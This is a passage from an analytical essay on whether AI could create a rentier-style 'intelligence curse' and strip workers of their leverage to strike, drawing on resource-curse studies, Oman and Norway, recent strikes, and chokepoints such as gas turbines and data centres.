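Haber and Menaldo pursued this possibility in a 2011 study, using data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own pasts. They found no evidence of a resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered from one. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They point out that many of the 53 countries did become more democratic, but that countries without oil made much more progress over the same period. They also found that the effect of oil changed over time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with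 and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it moved to democracy more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only the larger producers as oil countries.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil rents. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the money from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept better terms, and the rents went to the state. This explanation is plausible, and the result holds whichever year between 1982 and 1990 is used as the turning point. But Soviet power in Eastern Europe also collapsed in this period, which freed a group of countries that mostly had little oil, so the rents may not account for the whole gap.

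If Andersen and Ross are right, the evidence on oil fits AI less neatly than Drago and Laine suggest. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become "the new rentiers", with governments taxing them. Oil had no visible effect on democracy in the decades when private companies kept most of the rents. The oil statistics therefore support their prediction only if governments capture a large part of the income from AI. (Very rich companies could of course damage democracy in other ways, but that would need separate evidence.)

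These studies also mostly concern whether dictatorships become democracies. The United States and many other countries that use a lot of AI are already democracies, so it matters more whether a sudden flow of rents would undermine them. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

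### Norway

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse, and Drago and Laine call it a "resource miracle". Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But they add that Norway had a stable democracy and a competent, mostly honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Few countries have both, and a country without them cannot build them quickly.

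This is a good answer for most of the world. It works less well for the rich democracies, whose institutions are much more like Norway's than Congo's. But Norway is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. By Drago and Laine's own figures, about 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its people to work. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage large rents while it depends on its workers, but nobody has yet seen what a democracy does when it no longer depends on them.

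### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year in resource rents. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Eibl and Hertog (2023) report in *From Rents to Welfare* that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people there still live in abject poverty.

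Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money spend it on the public when an organised movement threatens to overthrow them. After companies found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the money. He thought education caused rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence and 0.8 per cent to education. A leftist revolt had begun in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and by 1970 a second group was attacking targets elsewhere in the country. That July the Sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed him with British backing. Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Oil income was growing as well, but it had also grown under Said, who built almost nothing.

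Oman's history could be a coincidence, and British advisers had much influence there. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at other countries where a movement seriously threatened the central government, and compared each with a weighted mix of countries that faced no such threat. In oil-rich countries, secondary-school enrolment was on average 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group over the following 15 years, and access to health care and basic education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in countries with little oil, or where rebels wanted to break away rather than take over the state. The exact enrolment figure deserves little weight, because it comes from only nine threatened countries and the pattern is clear only for leftist movements.

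The rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea behaved differently even though neither needed taxpayers, so revenue alone can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog trace it to the harm that people could do to a ruler. This is closer to Mitchell's thinking, because people win concessions by being dangerous, whether or not they are profitable. But the danger in Oman came from guerrillas, who did not have to be doing any important job, and Omanis got schools and clinics but not democracy. Eibl and Hertog also leave out strikes and demonstrations that have no organised aim of changing the regime, and doubt that brief unrest has lasting effects. Their study supports the theory that elites make concessions when they fear revolution, but provides little evidence about whether strikes would have worked.

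Drago and Laine discuss this study and give three reasons why revolt would not save people from the intelligence curse:

- Rulers would still have no economic reason to invest in people.
- Rulers who give way under threat can go back to repression later.
- AI would help states to detect almost any threat, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

The prediction that rulers would return to repression fits the evidence poorly. Eibl and Hertog expect existing welfare programmes to last, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. Oman's government had defeated the rebels by 1976, yet child deaths kept falling for decades. The point about surveillance and drones is much stronger. A government that no longer had to fear any opposition could cut welfare without worrying about giving people something to rally around. But this is an argument about force,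 and it would apply even to a government that still relied on income tax.

Some later writing on AI ignores the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies charge by. They call Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman rentier states and say that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Oman, where the child death rate in 2010 was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average. The mistake does not invalidate the case for the tax, but it obscures the possibility that a government living on AI income might keep its people healthy and comfortable while leaving them powerless.

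### Objections and remedies

Drago and Laine's first premise, that rulers look after people partly because people can vote them out, exposes the most serious gap in their argument. AI that replaced every worker would remove the economic reason for looking after people, but it would not by itself take away anyone's vote. For instance, when critics say that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine reply that nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools, but a politician who wanted parents' votes would have one.

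"The Intelligence Curse" argues that institutions follow economic incentives in the long run. It cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards hierarchy and that industry later rewarded freer and better-educated ones. It adds that states compete, so a country that spent heavily on people whose work it did not need might fall behind one that spent the money on AI. This is a reasonable account of change over centuries, but it gives little indication of how quickly an established democracy would give way to these incentives. A rich country could also accept slightly slower growth in order to keep spending on its people.

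Another objection is that wages can rise while labour's share of national income falls. Drago and Laine mention a gradual fall in that share as one way the curse might begin. But a worker's hourly wage is output per hour multiplied by labour's share of it. If output is 100 dollars an hour and workers get 60 per cent, they earn 60 dollars. If automation raises output to 130 dollars and cuts their share to 50 per cent, they earn 65. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied.

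Autor and Kausik's result means that a falling labour share is not enough to show that people are becoming poorer. But it does not cover the extreme case that worries Drago and Laine, since the wage in the model is zero if labour's share is zero. Autor and Kausik also warn that if workers own little of the capital, a falling labour share could bring political dangers like those of the resource curse.

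Drago and Laine propose three kinds of remedy in the last essay of *The Intelligence Curse*: technical defences against AI-enabled disasters, so that governments have less excuse to centralise control; tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them; and stronger democratic institutions. In April 2025 they thought people working with AI would remain competitive for at least a few years, but they admit this cannot last for ever. After that, they suggest measures such as a sovereign wealth fund that owns part of highly automated companies and must pay citizens a fixed share of its income.

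Some of these remedies are risky by the logic of the resource curse, because a government that depended on a token tax or on dividends from AI companies would itself be a rentier state. Regular payments would give people an income but nothing to withhold, so only votes or the threat of revolt could stop a later government from cutting the payments. Drago and Laine partly recognise this, and say that institutional solutions alone will not be stable.

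"The Intelligence Curse" also makes a proposal meant to keep the state dependent on its people. Each person would have AI agents that worked for them and relied on their judgement and local knowledge, and the state would tax the person's income rather than the agents' activity. The state would then still gain when its citizens prospered. But citizens would have leverage in Mitchell's sense only if they could withdraw their agents' work and nobody else's agents could easily take over.

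## Could AI take away workers' power to stop production?

Few writers, if any, seem to have applied Mitchell's argument to AI by name. Most of those who expect workers to lose their leverage argue from economics or from the history of automation. Ben Carroll, an American labour organiser who looks for chokepoints in the AI industry, comes closest to Mitchell but doesn't mention him.

Mitchell's new book, *The Alibi of Capital* (2026), repeats his claim that the move to oil dismantled the general strike, but it is mostly about finance. *The Opposite of Growth Is Not Degrowth* (Szombati 2026) describes the book's opening case, the taxi company Uber. Investors valued Uber at 82 billion dollars in 2019, although it owned no cars and had never made a profit. Mitchell argues that investors were buying a claim on roughly a fifth of every future fare. His theory of who profits from a technology explains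 little about who can stop it, so a comparison with AI has to start from his older argument about coal.

### The argument for lost leverage

An employer gives in to strikers when doing without them costs more than meeting their demands. If AI can do the same work at a similar price, doing without them costs very little. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick quotes an unnamed AI chief executive as saying that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

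In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond the workplace. They think people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments would keep replacing people with more competitive AI. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them, and each replacement would reduce that need a little. If the change is this gradual, a strike may never seem urgent to workers, and each strike would cost employers less than the one before.

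In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar outcome, which he considers unlikely but very bad, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. He expects AI to differ from earlier automation partly because it can do mental work and has uses in almost every industry. This matters for workers' leverage because those who lost their jobs to earlier machines, or at least their children, could usually find other jobs and strike there, whereas AI might replace them in those jobs too.

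AI looks more like oil than coal by Mitchell's conditions. Coal needed huge numbers of workers, while data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, need few. A report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power, cited in the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, found that data centres create one-hundredth as many jobs as other industries for the same amount of power. Coal also had to pass through particular junctions and ports, whereas a company can move an AI task between data centres in seconds, much more easily than a tanker can be sent to a different port.

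However, AI would weaken workers in a different way from oil. Oil let governments and employers rely less on miners, but a steelworks that switched to oil still needed steelworkers. AI could let each employer replace its own staff. It therefore mainly threatens Mitchell's condition that employers cannot easily replace the people who stop work. The layout of the supply network matters less if employers can replace everyone in it.

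Some jobs may be safer from automation. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell reports the economist Daniel Susskind's view that people may prefer human teachers and artists, and may feel morally obliged to keep humans involved in medicine and politics. Workers in those jobs could still strike effectively, at least until attitudes changed.

### A strike at a partly automated firm

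How much leverage workers keep depends on whether a firm's tasks depend on one another. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a day and AI can do a share *s* of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, as when translators each work on separate documents, a strike stops only the tasks that AI can't do and costs the firm (1 − *s*) × $100,000 a day. If every task is essential, as when a drug company must mix, test and approve a batch before selling it, a strike stops everything as long as people still do any of the tasks.

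| Share of tasks AI can do (*s*) | Daily cost of a strike if tasks are independent | Daily cost if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.9 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the firm started with 1,000 workers who each did an equal share of the work, and a strike by all of them cost the firm $100 per striker per day. When *s* reaches 0.9, the firm needs only 100 workers. If the tasks are independent, a strike by those 100 still costs $100 per striker per day. If every task is essential, the strike costs $1,000 per striker per day, so each remaining worker has ten times as much leverage. In either case, the other 900 have no work to withhold.

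A few workers could therefore keep great leverage, or even gain some, while most lost theirs. According to Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work*, the French philosopher André Gorz feared that automation would create a similar divide, with a small number of "elite waged workers" beside a mass of unemployed and casual ones.

If only a few workers could still stop production, everyone else's gains would depend on what those workers demanded. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Those employees had enormous leverage, and they used it to support their boss. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Elite workers do sometimes act for a wider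 cause, but they have less reason to than the miners, who lived among the people their demands would help.

The illustration leaves out two things that would weaken the last workers. AI may do a job too badly for normal use but well enough to keep a firm open until the strikers run out of savings. Also, if 100 strikers can cost a firm $100,000 a day, the firm has a strong reason to automate their jobs next. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) quotes Karl Marx's description of machinery as "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes", and argues that employers automate most where wages are high and workers resist. The Pennsylvania oil companies that built pipelines to get rid of the teamsters fit this argument well.

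Dorrell summarises a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that has a similar threshold for wages. In the model, wages can keep rising if some tasks remain too complex for AI and investment keeps up with automation, but they collapse if AI can do every task.

### Jobs, strikes and contracts so far

One early sign is that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by 13 per cent since 2022, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas finding that Carroll cites in Jacobin (2026). AI may not explain all of this, since interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back on hiring. If employers are hiring fewer beginners but keeping experienced staff, a strike today would cost them about as much as before. Workers would lose leverage later, as the experienced staff retired.

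Employers can also use AI as a threat before it can do the work. Butterick describes a technology company that laid off 40 per cent of its employees in early 2026. Its chief executive attributed the decision to AI, and the share price rose by nearly 25 per cent. Butterick thinks it makes little difference whether such layoffs reflect real gains from AI or only expected ones, because employers have an incentive to cut staff before their competitors do. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, he describes employers using AI to deskill and destabilise workers. In Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly calls AI a "cudgel" against the working class. If they are right, some of the lost leverage depends on workers believing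 the threat, and a strike could show that the employer still needs them.

Two American strikes won limits on automation. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023, and their contract stopped studios from treating AI-generated text as "source material". In October 2024 dockworkers closed the ports of the East and Gulf Coasts for three days. As Dorrell reports, they demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but they did win protections against fully automated equipment. (The automation terms came the following January, when the union was threatening to strike again.)

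Mitchell's argument would predict this difference in length, because a closed port holds up thousands of other businesses within days, whereas studios can live for months on films they have already made. The dockers also resemble the last 100 workers in the illustration. Shipping containers eliminated most dock jobs from the 1960s onwards, but the remaining dockers could still close a port.

Both strikes happened while employers still needed people for most of the work. They are therefore better evidence that workers can use their leverage to slow automation than that workers will keep that leverage. The dockers' contract expires in 2030, and they will then have to defend its terms with whatever leverage they have left. Coal miners face the same problem. Portside's *From Workplace to Wall St* reports that the United Mine Workers of America is now dealing with AI and automation in the mines.

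The best test would be a strike at a firm where AI could already do most of the work. Something close to this happened in 2023 at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Days after its helpline staff formed a union, the charity told them that the helpline would close, and it directed callers to a chatbot called Tessa. The charity denied that Tessa was a replacement, and took it offline within months, after users reported that it was giving dieting advice. Current AI is far more capable, so an employer that tried to replace unionised staff with a chatbot today might well succeed.

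### Chokepoints in the AI industry

AI also creates new work that people could stop. Carroll's main example is making gas turbines, which many data centres need for electricity. Three companies make over 75 per cent of the world's supply. Their main American plants, in Greenville, Charlotte and Savannah, employ about 2,500, 1,500 and 500 workers. One of the companies has orders booked into 2030, and New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) puts the wait for a large turbine at five to seven years. Carroll wants organisers to take jobs in these plants and build up to a general strike in May 2028.

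The three plants together employ about 4,500 people, less than 2% of the 260,000 who joined the British coal strike of 1890. A small group can still have great leverage, as the strike-cost example shows. The bigger difference is that factories burned coal every day, whereas a data centre buys a turbine once and runs it for decades. The coal strike threatened to close working factories, but a three-month turbine strike would lengthen a five-year wait by a twentieth and leave every existing data centre running. Turbine workers could probably win large concessions from their own employers, but they could only slow the AI industry's growth.

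Data centres need electricity continuously, and much of the new supply comes from natural gas. Gas travels by pipeline, so the people who supply it are in much the same position as Mitchell's oil workers.

Computer chips are another chokepoint, since a few factories in East Asia make nearly all the advanced ones. But these factories are highly automated. When several thousand Samsung Electronics workers went on strike in July 2024, the company reported no disruption to production, and the strikers returned to work within weeks without a deal. Governments have used this chokepoint more than workers have, notably the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In Mitchell's account, oil companies similarly gained more than oil workers did from the power to interrupt supply.

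Pasquinelli argues that the AI industry will always depend on fresh human work, because models deteriorate if companies train them on AI-generated text. Models have kept improving, which makes this less convincing. Even if he is right, the people who write this material are scattered across the world and each contributes very little, like the people who gathered wood for fuel before coal, so no group of them could withhold enough to disrupt the industry.

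### Local opposition to data centres

Residents also have leverage over AI companies, which need land, power and usually local permission to build data centres. The news site Heatmap asks about 4,000 Americans each quarter whether they would support a data centre near their home. As ZNetwork's *The Data Center Rebellion* reports, 43 per cent supported one and 42 per cent opposed it in August 2025. By spring 2026, 21 per cent supported one and 71 per cent opposed it. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, the organiser Astra Taylor calls data centres an "industry chokepoint" that local campaigns can use to raise wider questions about land, water and energy.

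This resembles workers' leverage because residents can hurt a company by refusing something it needs, then bargain over the terms. The political organiser Faiz Shakir told The Nation (2026) that he hopes communities will strike better deals this way. But residents, like turbine workers, can only block what companies have yet to build. A company that one town turns away can also try another, much as a tanker can go to another port. Preventing this takes widespread opposition, so the national poll matters more than any single victory.

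Unlike workers, residents do not lose power when jobs are automated. A town council can refuse a permit even if nobody in the town has a job. But residents' power comes from law and elections, so a state or national government could take it away.

Some of the workers best placed to stop data centre construction support it. Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, reports that unions in the skilled building trades have joined technology companies in resisting local opposition. These unions have leverage over the industry because their members build the data centres, but they have little reason to use it to stop AI because the construction provides those members with work.

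### Leverage that does not depend on work

People can also put pressure on governments and companies as voters, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken voting and consumer choice as well as labour, so these other kinds of pressure may not reliably replace strikes.

Taxes are the least promising source of leverage, because most people pay them out of wages and would have little to withhold if they lost their jobs. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's.

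Companies may need people as customers for longer than they need them as workers. Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes and AI* explains that the wages one firm pays are also income that people spend at other firms, so if every firm cuts wages at once, they all lose sales. Companies that sell to the general public might therefore support government payments to people without work. But no single firm gains by keeping its own wages high, and people living on such payments could hardly boycott food or housing. Firms could also make up for lost sales by selling more to each other and to the rich.

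Military service gave ordinary people leverage because rulers needed them to fight. Rulers sometimes fell when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti expects AI-controlled drones to defeat any armed uprising, as do Drago and Laine. An automated army would still need some people to maintain and supply it. Their refusal to work could be very effective, but there might be few of them, and a ruler could choose them for loyalty.

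Workers would still have the vote, which AI does not directly remove. The opposition to data centres suggests that voters still have some influence. Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) reports that Democratic strategists see the issue as a way to mobilise voters. Jacobin's *Socialists Can Lead in the Fight Against AI Data Centers* (2026) is more doubtful, because both main parties take money from technology companies.

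Borretti accepts that democracies might survive without needing their voters, but thinks this would be largely out of inertia. Pensioners are a reasonable counterexample. They cannot strike, yet politicians in most rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. But they are a minority in countries that still depend on workers, and those workers expect to draw pensions one day. Nobody knows whether politicians would treat voters as carefully if almost all of them were in the pensioners' position.
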